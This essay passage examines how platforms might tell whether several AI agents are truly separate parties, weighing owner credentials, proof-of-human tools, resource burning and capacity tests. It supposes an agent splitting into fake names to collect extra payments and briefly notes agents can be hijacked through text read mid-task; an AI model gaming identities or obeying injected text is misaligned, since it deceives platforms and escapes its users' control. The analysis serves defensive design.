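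Credentials for human owners come closest to the evidence that pure splits require. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends giving each person at most one root credential and linking every agent to the person or organization behind it, so that others can see which agents belong together. It compares this to issuing website security certificates, which became nearly universal after the service Let's Encrypt offered them free and automatically. No widely trusted issuer of this kind exists for AI agents.

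One early commercial attempt is a toolkit from the crypto project World that lets an agent prove a unique human is behind it without revealing who, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. In DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, the engineer argues that charging agents for access isn't enough to make it fair, because agents that can pay could buy up scarce goods such as tickets. Proof of a human would let a platform set a limit per person instead.

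A limit like this makes sense for tickets, but it would treat A's productive copy the same as an empty name. Proof that a human is behind an agent doesn't show who receives the agent's earnings. A could use a cousin's credential for its checking program, and a company with fifty employees might be able to present fifty credentials. A designer who wants to prevent splits would also have to trace where each agent's earnings go.

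Measured computing use is evidence that a participant has used resources. Gupta, Saia and Young's *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn* describes "resource burning", which requires participants to verifiably use up a resource such as computing power, so that false identities stay in the minority. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that researchers who propose resource tests generally aim to discourage false identities rather than rule them out. Computing use can be a badly misleading measure of work. When Carlini's sixteen instances all fixed the same bug, a meter would have recorded computing use by all of them but would not have shown that fifteen of the repairs were unnecessary.

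Owner credentials and simultaneous jobs together would distinguish many of the cases. Suppose the credentials trace both names, A1 and A2, to A, and B gives each name a manual to translate at the same time. If only one translation arrives on time, A2 probably has no working program behind it. If both arrive, A has the capacity of two agents. A could also split its work between two real programs, so that A1 translates and A2 checks. No capacity test would expose this split, but the credentials would show that one party is collecting both payments.

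None of this evidence shows that an agent decides for itself, though some of it can count against independence. Otsuka and colleagues describe access tokens that record both the agent and the user it acts for, and an agent with such a token is working under someone else's authority. But the lack of a token doesn't prove independence. Nor does a valid token prove that the user is still in control, because an attacker can hijack an agent through text it reads during a task while its credentials remain valid.

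B would learn more about whether A2 is a separate party from contracts and bank accounts than from the agent's output, because those records may show whether A2 can refuse a job and keep what it earns.
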